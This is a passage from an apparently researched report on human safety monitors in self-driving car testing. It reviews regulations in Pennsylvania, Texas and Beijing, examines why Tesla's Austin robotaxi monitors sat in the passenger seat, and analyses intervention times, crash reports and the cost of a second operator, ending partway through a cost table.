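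The federal government left these choices to the states and the companies. By 2019, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, had published three versions of its guidance on automated vehicles. It invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require them, and 16 had submitted one. The NTSB found little in the guidance on how to train or oversee operators. Test operators are hard to regulate partly because federal rules traditionally cover the vehicle and state rules cover the driver, while a test operator is both the driver and a safeguard for an unfinished vehicle. A second operator is even harder to classify.

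Industry standards did not fill the gap. In March 2015, the engineering body SAE International published J3018, guidelines for testing prototype automated driving systems on public roads. The guidelines assume that a person in the car supervises the test. They cover operator training and oversight, route choice, a gradual move to harder roads, and how and when to switch the automation off. The NTSB's summary of the 2015 edition mentions no crew size. Another standard, UL 4600, was close to approval in late 2019, but it concerned finished vehicles and was not expected to give full guidance on testing.

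These bodies had little research to draw on. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state rules made testing safer, and it cautioned that California's and Pennsylvania's approaches were not necessarily the best. It recommended that developers submit plans for dealing with inattentive operators. This is more flexible than requiring a fixed crew size, but it depends on officials being able to tell a good plan from a poor one.

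### From two people to none

Pennsylvania's legislature eventually gave PennDOT its binding powers in Act 130, signed in November 2022, but the law also provided a path to commercial driverless operation, as PennDOT explains. The department's first guidelines under the act, from December 2023, covered cars with a driver present. In October 2024, PennDOT adopted new guidelines that let certified companies operate with nobody in the driver's seat.

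Under the act's operating requirements, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a certified company may run its cars "with or without" a driver and need not have a second person. A driver may monitor and control the car remotely from anywhere in the United States, according to PennDOT's questions and answers (2024). Up to three lorries, buses or military vehicles may also travel close together under electronic control as a platoon, and one of the vehicles behind the leader may have no driver.

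Instead of a crew, the law requires a car without a driver to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, if its automated driving system fails and can no longer do all the driving. This protects people when the system detects its own failure. It would not have helped Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's software was still running but had wrongly predicted her path. Catching such an error requires either better software or a person who is watching the road and can intervene.

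## Why did Tesla put its monitors in the passenger seat?

Tesla does not appear to have publicly explained why it seated its Austin monitors in the front passenger seat instead of behind the wheel. The most likely explanation is that it wanted someone aboard for safety, but also wanted the driver's seat empty because Elon Musk, its chief executive, had promised investors a car with nobody in it. The safety motive is well supported, but the evidence for the second motive is circumstantial and comes almost entirely from outside the company.

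### Earlier passenger-seat monitors

Tesla adopted this arrangement nearly eight years after Waymo, which moved employees to the passenger or back seat near Phoenix in October 2017. In late August 2018, the Russian internet company Yandex opened a taxi service in the town of Innopolis with a safety engineer in the passenger seat. It gave rides the same way at the CES technology show in Las Vegas the following January, at speeds of up to 45 mph. The BBC's *CES 2020* describes a ride a year later in which the engineer had a large red button.

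Cruise, backed by General Motors and Honda, also put its operator in the passenger seat when it tested cars in San Francisco in December 2020. Axios' *Cruise unleashes driverless test cars in San Francisco* (2020) reports that the operator held a "kill switch" and had no access to the normal controls. California still treated the cars as driverless, so Cruise needed a driverless testing permit, which covered only five cars. Cruise began in a few neighbourhoods, and a spokesperson said that it would eventually remove this operator too, according to CBT News. Waymo had deployed cars in America with nobody behind the wheel three years earlier, although Automotive Fleet's *Cruise Tests Fully Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (2020) calls Cruise's deployment the country's first.

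Beijing made putting the safety operator in the passenger seat a stage of its permit system. In October 2021 it opened a pilot zone and divided tests with an empty driver's seat into three stages, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The operator sat first in the passenger seat, then in the back row, and finally left the car. China Daily's *Beijing Enters into Robotaxi Commercialization* (2023) gives a slightly different sequence, which starts with someone in the driver's seat and leaves out the back row.

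In Beijing, the two leading companies, Baidu and Pony.ai, went from commercial service with a supervisor in the passenger seat to service with no supervisor in the car in under eleven months. On 28 April 2022 the city approved 14 cars for trial commercial service with a supervisor in the front passenger seat; until then, Xinhua reports, the supervisor had to sit in the driver's seat whenever passengers were aboard. That November the city let the supervisor move to the back in up to ten cars per company, China Daily reported. By January 2023 Pony.ai had a permit to test ten cars with nobody aboard and safety officers monitoring them remotely. On 17 March, after a three-month pilot, both companies received approval to carry passengers commercially without a supervisor in the car, according to China Daily's *Beijing greenlights operation of unmanned self-driving vehicles* (2023).

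To reach the last stage, cars had to meet a regulator's requirements, which included test mileage and a disengagement rate. By Pony.ai's own account, all ten of its cars passed without any safety issues.

These companies probably chose the passenger seat as a rehearsal for having no driver. None of them seems to have argued that it was safer than the driver's seat. An operator with a steering wheel can correct a small error almost without thinking, and the company may then never learn whether the car would have recovered by itself. An operator who can only stop the car has to let it finish the manoeuvre or end the trip. The rehearsal makes most sense after tests with someone at the wheel have shown that the car seldom needs a person to steer it. Beijing required this order.

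### The Austin launch

On an earnings call on 29 January 2025, Musk said Tesla was confident of launching "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving" in Austin that June (Mathews, 2025). He added that the cars would be "in the wild with no one in them", according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Self-Driving Taxis Launching in Austin in June* (2025). Both statements rule out an employee in the passenger seat.

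Musk became more guarded as the launch approached. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to Tesla on 8 May about possible safety problems. Musk said Tesla would watch the cars very carefully and that "as confidence grows, less of that will be needed", according to RetailWire. In June he gave a tentative date of the 22nd and wrote that Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety", Fortune (2025) reported.

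The service opened on that date with about ten Model Y cars, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Condon (2025), in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, puts the number at 10 or 12. Riders needed an invitation and paid a flat $4.20. Most were Tesla supporters, and many streamed their rides live, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025). The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight within a fixed area that excluded airports, and Tesla also watched them remotely.

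An employee whom Tesla called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat on every ride. The monitors checked riders' identities but mostly avoided conversation. Smart Cities Dive asked Tesla what the monitor's role was and whether the monitor could intervene to prevent an accident, but received no reply.

### What the law required

Texas law did not require Tesla to put anyone in the car. The rules in force at the launch dated from 2017, and the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* sets them out alongside the amendments that replaced them. The 2017 rules allowed an automated car to operate with no one aboard if it could obey traffic law, had a recording device, met federal standards, and was registered and insured. Cities and state agencies could not add their own rules, so Austin could not have required a monitor either.

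The governor signed the new act on 20 June 2025, two days before the launch. It requires a company to get state authorisation before carrying passengers commercially without a human driver, and to give the state a plan for how emergency services should deal with the cars. Some state lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait until the act took effect on 1 September. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the state could not enforce the authorisation requirement until 28 May 2026, and a DMV news release confirms that enforcement began then. That was later than Smart Cities Dive implied when it wrote that Tesla would have to comply with the new regulations before operating without a human driver.

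The authorisation requires little evidence. The applicant signs a statement that its cars can obey traffic law and can come to a stable stop if the automation fails. The department has to approve any complete application, but it can restrict or revoke the authorisation later if the cars cause, or are likely to cause, serious injury.

| Place and date | Could the driver's seat be empty? | What the company had to do first |
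|---|---|---|
| Texas, at the June 2025 launch | Yes | Meet the basic requirements for the car |
| Texas, from 28 May 2026 | Yes | For commercial rides, also obtain authorisation on the strength of a written statement |
| California | Only with a driverless permit | Obtain the permit and monitor the car remotely |
| Beijing, from October 2021 | Yes, in permit stages | Meet entry requirements, including mileage |

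The new Texas act's definition of a human driver cannot explain why Tesla chose the passenger seat. The act does not specify a seat. It defines a human driver as a person in the car who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes braking and monitoring the road. On one reading, a monitor who watches the road and can stop the car might qualify from the passenger seat, and Tesla would then not have needed authorisation. But a person at the wheel would have met the definition more clearly.

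In California, Tesla's staff sat in the driver's seat. According to WardsAuto, Tesla said on its July 2025 earnings call that its next market would be San Francisco, with a human at the wheel. California's permit system is the simplest explanation, since Cruise had needed a driverless permit there for the same arrangement that Tesla was using in Austin. The difference between the two states is therefore weak evidence of which seat Tesla thought safer, but it does show that Tesla had a free choice in Texas.

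### Caution, appearances and investors

Caution explains why Tesla used safety monitors, but not why it seated them on the side without a steering wheel or pedals. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* calls the passenger seat "undoubtedly less safe", though it accepts the added risk was modest while the cars kept to slower streets.

When the Austin service expanded onto highways on 1 September 2025, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat. Teslarati's *Tesla explains why Robotaxis now have safety monitors in the driver’s seat* reports that the company tied the change to highway trips. Tesla evidently wanted someone who could drive where a crash would be most severe. This suggests that it had not chosen the passenger seat because of the safety argument for it, which is that a person without pedals cannot cause a crash by pressing one, as Waymo's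 operator apparently did in Mountain View in 2018.

Electrek suspected a legal motive because the new Texas act took effect on the same day. It argued that with an employee at the wheel the system would count as driver assistance, so Tesla could avoid the new requirements for automated cars. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Robotaxi Tech Is So Revolutionary, It's Moving The 'Safety Monitor'* also linked the move to the law. The matching dates lend the theory some support, but it fits badly with the rest of the evidence. A company trying to escape the act would have moved every monitor, not only those on highway trips, and the state could not enforce the authorisation requirement for almost nine more months. Electrek also assumed that an automated car in the legal sense must have no human oversight, but the legislature had just deleted the words "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator"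 from its definition of an automated driving system, which now depends on what the system can do, regardless of whether anyone is supervising it.

Observers more often say that Tesla wanted the driver's seat to look empty. Electrek called the launch arrangement "more about optics than safety". Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* repeats the claim but credits Electrek, so the two articles amount to one opinion. Landymore, writing for Futurism, thought the seating helped Musk get out of his promise of a fully driverless service. None of the three articles cites a Tesla employee or an internal document.

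The circumstances favour the explanation that Tesla put its monitors in the passenger seat to make the cars look driverless. Tesla had promised a car with nobody in it, and it invited riders who were likely to film what they saw. A nine-second clip of a test car with "Robotaxi" on its door had more than 15 million views within about a day, according to Fortune. With an employee at the wheel, the new service would have looked much like an ordinary Tesla using the driver-assistance software that owners already had.

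But a company that wants to show an empty driver's seat may still be running a genuine test. Yandex used its passenger-seat engineer at a trade show, and Cruise released a video of its first trip. Tesla's preparation is a better reason for suspicion. Electrek pointed out that Waymo had tested in Austin for six months with safety drivers and then for another six without them. Clips of a marked Tesla robotaxi began circulating less than two weeks before the launch, though Tesla may have tested there earlier with someone at the wheel. If Tesla had little experience of driving Austin's streets with an operator who could steer, it put the monitor in the passenger seat mainly to meet the launch date, rather than as a stage in a testing programme.

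Investors gave Tesla a strong reason to meet its launch deadline. Condon recounts that in 2019, 2020 and 2024, Musk predicted robotaxis would arrive the following year. Tesla's car sales were falling, and its market value had recently dropped by $150 billion after Musk quarrelled with President Trump, although the shares had since partly recovered. Another delay would have been embarrassing, and Tesla could defend a launch with monitors more easily than no launch.

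Putting the monitor in the passenger seat did not improve the economics of the business, because Tesla still needed one employee per car. After the July earnings call, Fortune (2025) complained that Tesla had still not said when it would remove the monitors, and that the service could not grow quickly until it did. In *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025), Elias Martinez, who runs a community tracker of Tesla's self-driving software, argued that the cars were nowhere near safe enough to run without monitors. By then, one monitor had had to stop a car at a railway crossing as a train approached. Pressure from investors therefore explains the launch date better than it explains the seat, unless Tesla expected pictures of an empty driver's seat to be enough to reassure them.

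### How the monitors left

In January 2026 Musk announced on X that Tesla was starting to give rides in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". Landymore reported that fans had seen several cars without one about a month earlier. The announcement was accurate but left out that monitors were following the taxis in other cars, as Hurd reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*. A following car needs at least one employee, so this stage saved no labour. But it removed the only employee who could act from inside the taxi, so Tesla must have either trusted the software more than it had in June 2025 or been under more pressure to appear to trust it.

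In June 2026 Tesla announced unsupervised rides across the Austin metropolitan area, according to RTTNews' *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin*. Texas was enforcing its authorisation rule by then, so Tesla would have needed authorisation to carry paying passengers this way.

Sources disagree about when the last monitors left. Musk's announcement could be read as meaning January, and Tesla's as meaning June. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese report of 20 August, says the service may only then have become fully driverless. It cites what the founder of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the fleet, told The Verge about the previous two weeks. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*, is similarly tentative. DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员* (2026), a machine-written summary that needs some caution, gives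 the tracker's count as 170 trips by 54 cars, all without a monitor. Even if those trips were a random sample, nearly 2 percent of all trips could still have had a monitor aboard.

Tesla's own mileage figures support a summer date for the removal of Austin's last regular monitors. The company reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than one million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The cars therefore averaged at most about 15,000 miles a week between late January and late July, and about 100,000 a week after that. Some of the increase came from other cities, but unmonitored service must have been small for most of the first half of the year. DoNews adds that the tracker's August figures partly reflect corrections to its data, so the actual change may have come somewhat before the tracker showed it. The last regular monitors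 in Austin probably left between June and the middle of August.

On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. A monitor would take one of the two seats and have no driver's seat to move to. Tesla's head of AI said the service was open to the entire public. Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar, had predicted at the 2025 launch that Tesla would not reach that point until 2028. NHTSA said it was evaluating the situation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). Its concern was the missing controls, which federal standards generally require, rather than the absence of a monitor. Tesla appears to have certified the car itself, as American manufacturers normally do.

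Tesla still puts some test operators in the driver's seat, however. In November 2026, about two dozen Cybercabs were on public roads around Detroit with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (2026). Michigan's rules may have influenced that decision, but fitting a steering wheel to a car designed without one suggests that Tesla, like other developers, prefers to start on unfamiliar roads with someone who can drive.

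### What Tesla published at each step

| Date | Who was in Tesla's cars | Reported by | What Tesla offered as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Austin: monitor in the passenger seat | Condon | Musk's assurances about safety |
| 1 September 2025 | Austin highway trips: monitor in the driver's seat | Electrek, Teslarati | An explanation of the seating |
| January 2026 | Austin: no monitor on some rides; monitors in following cars | Landymore, Hurd | Musk's announcement |
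| June 2026 | Unsupervised rides across the Austin area | RTTNews | A launch announcement |
| August 2026 | Austin: no monitor on any recorded trip | IT之家, Bonk | None reported; the figures are an outside tracker's |
| 3 September 2026 | Cybercab in Austin: passengers only | James, Stanciuc | A total of over one million unsupervised miles |
| November 2026 | Detroit: test drivers at temporary steering wheels | The Machine Record | None reported |

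The mileage total is the only number in the last column, and it came after Tesla had removed the monitors. It doesn't measure how safely the cars drove. Even if those million miles had passed without a severe injury, the true rate of severe injuries could have been as high as one in about 330,000 miles. Waymo's 6.1 million miles in 2019 were also too few to settle that rate.

Before the launch, Electrek wrote that the public had to take Musk's word that Tesla was being cautious. It later asked Tesla to release disengagement data covering millions of miles. Such data have weaknesses, but they would have been more informative than usual in Austin, because a passenger-seat monitor has few ways to intervene and little reason to stop a car carrying customers without cause. Monthly counts of stops by monitors, along with miles driven, would have shown whether the need for monitors was shrinking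 before Tesla removed them.

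## How well can a monitor in the passenger seat watch and intervene?

A monitor in the front passenger seat can stop the car. Riders described two occasions in the first month of Tesla's Austin service when a monitor did so before a collision. The monitor cannot steer or accelerate, and probably takes longer to apply the brakes than an operator with a foot over the pedal. The seat's effect on attention is harder to establish, partly because Tesla's crash reports contain almost nothing about what its monitors were doing.

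### What the monitors could press

Touchscreen buttons are the monitor's most clearly documented way to intervene. At the launch, Engadget reported that Tesla's robotaxis had buttons for asking the car to pull over or stop in its lane, and Tesla tells riders that they can always request either. Within days, a rider filmed a monitor using one. Futurism reported that the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" when the car, turning towards its drop-off point, did not react to a UPS truck reversing into the same spot.

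The monitors may also have been able to stop the car with a button on the passenger door. Livestreams showed them keeping a hand over the button that normally opens the door throughout the ride. Aregay, in *Elon Musk Responds to The Suggestion*, reports that owners of ordinary Teslas pressed the same button while their cars were driving themselves, and nothing happened. He infers that Tesla had turned it into an emergency brake in the robotaxis. Musk replied to the speculation only with laughing emojis. The American Bazaar and Electrek both reported a "kill switch" as fact.

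Aregay's inference is reasonable, since few people would hold a finger over a door button for a whole ride without a purpose. But the monitor who stopped for the UPS truck used the screen, which is odd if the door button was an emergency brake. Perhaps the button braked too hard to use with a customer in the car when there was still time to stop more gently. Tesla appears to have confirmed only the pull-over and stop requests. In a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), it described the powers of its remote staff in detail but did not mention what the monitors in the cars could do.

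### From seeing a hazard to stopping

To intervene, a person has to see the hazard, judge that the car won't deal with it, operate a control and wait for the brakes to act. Seeing and judging should take about the same time in either seat if the view is equally good. The seats differ more in the other two steps. An operator moves a foot a few centimetres and decides how hard to brake, while a monitor presses a button, or finds one on a screen, and the software sets the braking force.

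Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, about the top speed that The American Bazaar gives for the first Austin rides, when a pedestrian becomes visible in its lane 170 feet ahead. Assume that a person takes 1.5 seconds to see and judge the situation, 0.2 seconds to press a pedal or button already under the foot or finger, and one second to find and tap a button on the screen, and that the car takes 0.3 seconds to act on either kind of button. Full braking is 0.92 g, as police measured for Uber's car in Tempe, and gentle braking is 0.4 g. These times and braking rates are not measurements of Tesla's cars.

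| Control | Time before braking begins | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal, foot over it | 1.7 seconds | Full | Car stops about 12 feet short |
| Door button, finger on it | 2.0 seconds | Full | Car hits the pedestrian at about 12 mph |
| Door button, finger on it | 2.0 seconds | Gentle | Car hits the pedestrian at about 31 mph |
| Touchscreen button | 2.8 seconds | Full | Car hits the pedestrian at about 38 mph |

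The door button adds only 0.3 seconds of delay, and an operator whose foot was resting on the floor could easily be that much slower to brake. How hard the car brakes after the press matters more, but Tesla has not made that public. The touchscreen is a poor emergency control at this speed, because the car travels 65 feet farther than it would with an operator braking. At 10 mph the same delay adds only 16 feet, which may be why the touchscreen was good enough to avoid the UPS truck.

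A driving instructor also sits in the passenger seat, but has a second brake pedal linked to the learner's. An instructor with a foot over that pedal would match the first row of the table, so the monitor brakes more slowly because the pedal is missing, not because of the seat. An instructor can also brake lightly, or reach across and correct the steering. A monitor in a Model Y could reach the wheel too, though awkwardly, and it is unclear whether Tesla allowed it.

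### When stopping is the wrong response

Hetzner quotes Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast whose robotaxi failed to react to an approaching train in July 2025. The monitor held the car at the crossing until the train had passed. Stopping worked because the car had not reached the rails. If it had been on them, the monitor would have needed to accelerate, because a stop command would have left everyone in the train's path.

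Pulling over can also be dangerous. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed a turn in April 2026 and tried to pull over on a highway, which frightened its passenger and led a person to intervene. The software initiated that maneuver, but a monitor who used a command to make the car pull over there would have created the same danger. By then, Tesla had put its Austin monitors behind the wheel for highway trips.

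Even on slower roads, a car that stops unexpectedly may get hit from behind. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, classified 1,437 crashes of automated cars for NHTSA and found that rear-end collisions were the most common type, at 31 percent. A stationary car may also need to get out of the way. In a May 2026 report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a construction truck stopped abruptly in front of a Tesla on a narrowed street and then reversed into it. An operator at the wheel might have backed away, although Espeland quotes a case in which an operator did so and the other vehicle still hit the car.

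If the car stops and won't continue, a monitor in the passenger seat may have to get out and change seats to move it, while an operator in the driver's seat can just take the wheel. During a ride by the investment firm Ark Invest in the summer of 2025, a robotaxi would not turn left from a turning lane into a car park. The monitor got out in the road, walked round to the driver's seat and made the turn manually. Jalopnik noted that traffic was light, so the risk was modest that time. Electrek (2025) argued that the arrangement endangers the monitor.

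Tesla's remote staff can also move a stuck car. According to Tesla's letter, they may take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. They therefore cannot make up for the monitor's lack of a steering wheel in an emergency at 40 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla and the six other companies the senator asked all refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

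The best argument for not giving the monitor a steering wheel is that people also cause crashes by steering, and a monitor with only a stop button cannot swerve into another vehicle. In Espeland's data, test cars with an operator were involved in 30 sideswipes with vehicles travelling in the same direction while the automation was on, and the test car struck the other vehicle in one of them. In another 24, the operator had deliberately switched the automation off, and the test car struck the other vehicle in eight. Operators probably took over when things were already going wrong, so the difference does not prove that their steering caused the extra collisions.

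### Attention from the passenger seat

In an American car the monitor sits on the right, farther than the driver from oncoming traffic and from anyone crossing from a central median, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe. The left door mirror is angled for the driver, so it is of little use to the monitor. The monitor has a better view of the right-hand kerb, where people step out between parked cars. That view may make up for the disadvantages on a residential street, but not at an unprotected left turn.

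The monitor also has no wheel or pedals to hover over, as Uber required its operators to do. Hovering shortens reactions and may remind people to stay ready. It also lets them notice the wheel starting to turn under their hands, an early sign of what the car is about to do. Keeping a finger on a door button could remind the monitor to stay ready, but it wouldn't give that early sign.

A monitor who can only tell the car to stop has more reason to hesitate, because every intervention interrupts a paying customer's ride and may stop the car in moving traffic. The monitor will therefore tend to wait for stronger evidence that the car has made a mistake and intervene later, even when watching closely.

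Riders might distract the monitor by talking, but they might also make the monitor more attentive. Many of the first riders were filming, and a monitor on a livestream has a strong reason not to look at a phone. In Klinger's experiment with flashing lights, having a companion helped only when the companion could tell how well the person was doing. Riders with cameras are closer to that kind of companion than a silent colleague is, though the effect would presumably fade once rides became ordinary and riders stopped filming.

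The monitors couldn't type much with one hand at the door for a whole ride, so they probably didn't have to do the kind of logging that occupied Uber's event taggers, though the centre screen beside them could still have drawn their attention. None of the experiments on vigilance or shared monitoring described earlier put the watcher in a car's passenger seat, so the effects of the view, the missing controls and the riders are inferred.

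The best-known lapse by Tesla's staff happened in San Francisco, where they sit behind the wheel rather than in the passenger seat. In November 2025, Electrek (2025) reported a rider's video of an employee asleep in a robotaxi there. The rider said that the man fell asleep at least three times during the trip and that the car's beeping woke him, according to Futurism's *Passenger Alarmed When Tesla Robotaxi “Safety” Driver Falls Completely Asleep*. Having a wheel and pedals evidently did not keep him awake. It is unclear whether passenger-seat monitors had an alert like the one that woke him. In its letter to the senator, Tesla described software that detects inattentive remote staff but mentioned no such check on the monitors in the cars.

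Fortune (2025) reported that videos from the first day in Austin showed robotaxis driving erratically and sometimes breaking traffic rules with a monitor in the front seat. Videos of the road can't show whether the monitors missed these errors or saw them and decided that stopping in the lane would be worse.

### Crashes with a monitor aboard

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. For most of a year, Tesla redacted the crash description in every report as confidential business information, the only operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The descriptions became public in May 2026. A copy of one at Platform Aeronaut includes Tesla's statement that it had lifted the redaction without materially changing the facts.

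*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) covers 17 reports, all of which record a monitor in the car. It gives the robotaxis' average speed as 5.9 mph.

| What happened | Crashes | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi while it was stopped or creeping | 7 | 0 to 2 mph |
| A reversing car or a dog ran into the moving robotaxi | 2 | 6 and 27 mph |
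| The automation hit a fixed object or a parked vehicle | 5 | 1 to 18 mph |
| A tyre burst on uneven pavement and then touched the kerb | 1 | 17 mph |
| A remote operator drove into a fence or a barricade | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |

Neither a monitor nor an operator at the wheel could have done anything about the first seven. A monitor had the best chance of preventing the five collisions with a chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, an electricity pole and a kerb, four of which happened at 6 mph or less. At 1 mph, a car travels only four feet even in the touchscreen's 2.8 seconds. But the reports do not mention a monitor pressing stop in any of the 17 crashes, so it is impossible to tell whether the monitors missed these objects, pressed too late or trusted the car to stop. The robotaxi scraped the tow truck with its left mirror, on the side the monitor sees worst. A person in the driver's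 seat would have been beside the gap and could have steered away.

In the descriptions, monitors mainly ask for help. In July 2025 a monitor requested support when a robotaxi would not move off. A remote operator took control, turned across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade. At 8 mph a car covers about 12 feet a second, so a monitor watching it cross a street had perhaps a second or two to react. An operator with a brake pedal would have had a better chance of stopping the car in time, since it is unclear whether the stop button works while somebody is driving remotely.

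The fence collision caused a minor injury. In another July crash, an SUV hit the back of a slow-moving robotaxi, and the monitor later sought medical evaluation. Neither robotaxi was carrying passengers, so the two people hurt in these 17 crashes were probably both monitors.

The federal data are also badly suited to showing what a monitor did. When an operator is at the wheel, NHTSA's analysts can see whether they deliberately switched off the automation before impact. According to Espeland, operators did so in 10 of 38 crashes in which the test car hit something in front of it. A monitor's stop command presumably leaves the automation on, because the software carries out the stop, so a late attempt to prevent a crash would look the same in the data as no attempt.

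The descriptions also don't say where the monitor sat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitor "behind the wheel" in both of the remote-driving crashes. For the July 2025 crash, this is hard to reconcile with Tesla's practice at the time, unless the car, which had no passengers, was on a test run with different seating. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* tells emergency services that nobody will be in the driver's seat in autonomous mode, while Electrek describes monitors sitting there on highway trips. The crashes happened on city streets and in car parks, so most of the monitors were probably in the passenger seat.

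By February 2026 the fleet had crashed 14 times in roughly 800,000 paid miles, or once every 57,000 miles, according to an Electrek estimate quoted by Fortune (2026). Electrek called this nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. The comparison is harsh because the fleet's count includes minor incidents that few people would report, such as a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stationary car.

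Such estimates also change as more reports arrive. In October 2025, Electrek calculated one crash every 62,500 miles, which implies four in the first 250,000 miles. The full set of reports lists at least seven by then, or about one every 36,000 miles. It lists about eight more over roughly the next 550,000 miles, through the end of January, or one every 69,000. The crash rate seems to have fallen by about half while monitors were still in the cars, though there were few crashes and the two mileage totals may not count the same trips.

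### Crashes without one

On 22 July 2026 Tesla's head of AI told investors that the unsupervised fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). There were still crashes in the federal data, where a critical newsletter, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts three a month without a monitor from May to July. Two days before the investor call, Electrek (2026) had reported a crash in Houston for which Tesla listed a remote operator as the driver.

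Motorhead counts nine more such crashes in August and six in September. In one crash without a monitor, someone needed hospital treatment. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes by mid-November for the Cybercab alone, some of which Motorhead may also have counted.

| | With a monitor | Without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted by Motorhead, July 2025 to September 2026 | 19 | 24 |
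| Miles | About 800,000 by February 2026 | Nearly 2 million by the end of September 2026 |
| Miles per crash | About 57,000, from 14 crashes by February | About 83,000 |

The reported figures show fewer crashes per mile after the monitors left, but the mileage is uncertain. Tesla had reported just over one million unsupervised miles on 3 September, so the fleet would have had to drive almost as far again in four weeks to reach the mileage used here. At the summer's pace of about 100,000 miles a week, it would have reached about 1.4 million miles and crashed once every 58,000 miles, almost exactly the same rate as with monitors. NHTSA also warns that its totals may count some crashes twice.

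Neither result shows that the monitors were useless. Tesla kept changing the software, and the crash rate was already falling before most of the monitors left. The unsupervised cars later drove in Dallas and Houston as well as Austin, and some were Cybercabs. The two periods also overlap, since in the spring of 2026 all but a handful of the roughly 50 robotaxis still had a monitor in the passenger seat, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. Tesla presumably chose those few cars and their routes carefully. People also watched some of the cars that had no monitor inside. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026), employees followed some of the early unsupervised cars, and some monitors worked remotely at the launch.

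Individual crashes are somewhat more informative. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes a driverless robotaxi that a passenger filmed in Austin in August 2026. The car crept up to a row of plastic posts, backed away, crept forward again and then drove through them. A monitor would have had plenty of time to press stop. In September a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider reportedly sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). Pressing stop would have helped little unless the monitor had seen the hole early, but an operator might have steered around it.

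The largest gap in the record is how many crashes monitors prevented, for which Electrek noted in the autumn of 2025 that there were no data. The public knows about the UPS truck and the railway crossing only because riders described them. Hetzner reported that volunteers who track Tesla's customer software were then recording a critical disengagement, a serious error that made the driver take over, about every 340 miles. If the Austin cars had been no better, they would have made about 735 such errors in their first 250,000 miles. Most would not have ended in a collision even without a monitor, and the Austin software was probably newer and the streets more familiar to it. But if monitors had prevented only seven crashes in those miles, the cars would have crashed twice as often without them.

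## What does a second person cost, and can cheaper measures replace one?

A second person in a test car costs roughly $1 to $3 a mile in wages and benefits. Cheaper measures can take over the logging and do much to keep the operator attentive, but hardly any can detect a pedestrian the operator has missed.

### The cost of a seat

Each crew member's cost per mile is the hourly cost of employing them divided by the car's average speed. At $35 an hour, that is $2.33 at 15 mph and half as much at 30 mph.

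Published wages give similar figures. Just after the Tempe crash, Adecco, a staffing agency that works with Waymo, was advertising entry-level operator jobs at $20 an hour, according to Claims Journal (2018). In June 2026, ZipRecruiter (2026) put the average US wage for the job at $23.91, with most operators earning between $20.91 and $26.20. Transdev, a contractor that supplies operators to Waymo, pays more in California. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Operator* (2025) lists at least $28 an hour in Los Angeles, and its *Self Driving Vehicle Operator* (2025) lists at least $29 in San Francisco.

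An employer pays for benefits and payroll taxes as well as wages. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), wages make up 70 percent of what private employers spend on staff, so dividing a wage by 0.7 gives the approximate cost of employing someone.

Speeds are harder to find. On the night of the Tempe crash, Uber's car passed the same stretch of Mill Avenue twice, 23.5 minutes apart, on an 11.2-mile loop, so it averaged about 29 mph, including stops. That was on a Sunday evening, and a car in a crowded city centre would be slower, so the table uses an assumed speed of 15 mph there.

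| Wage | Hourly employment cost | Cost per mile at 15 mph | Cost per mile at 29 mph |
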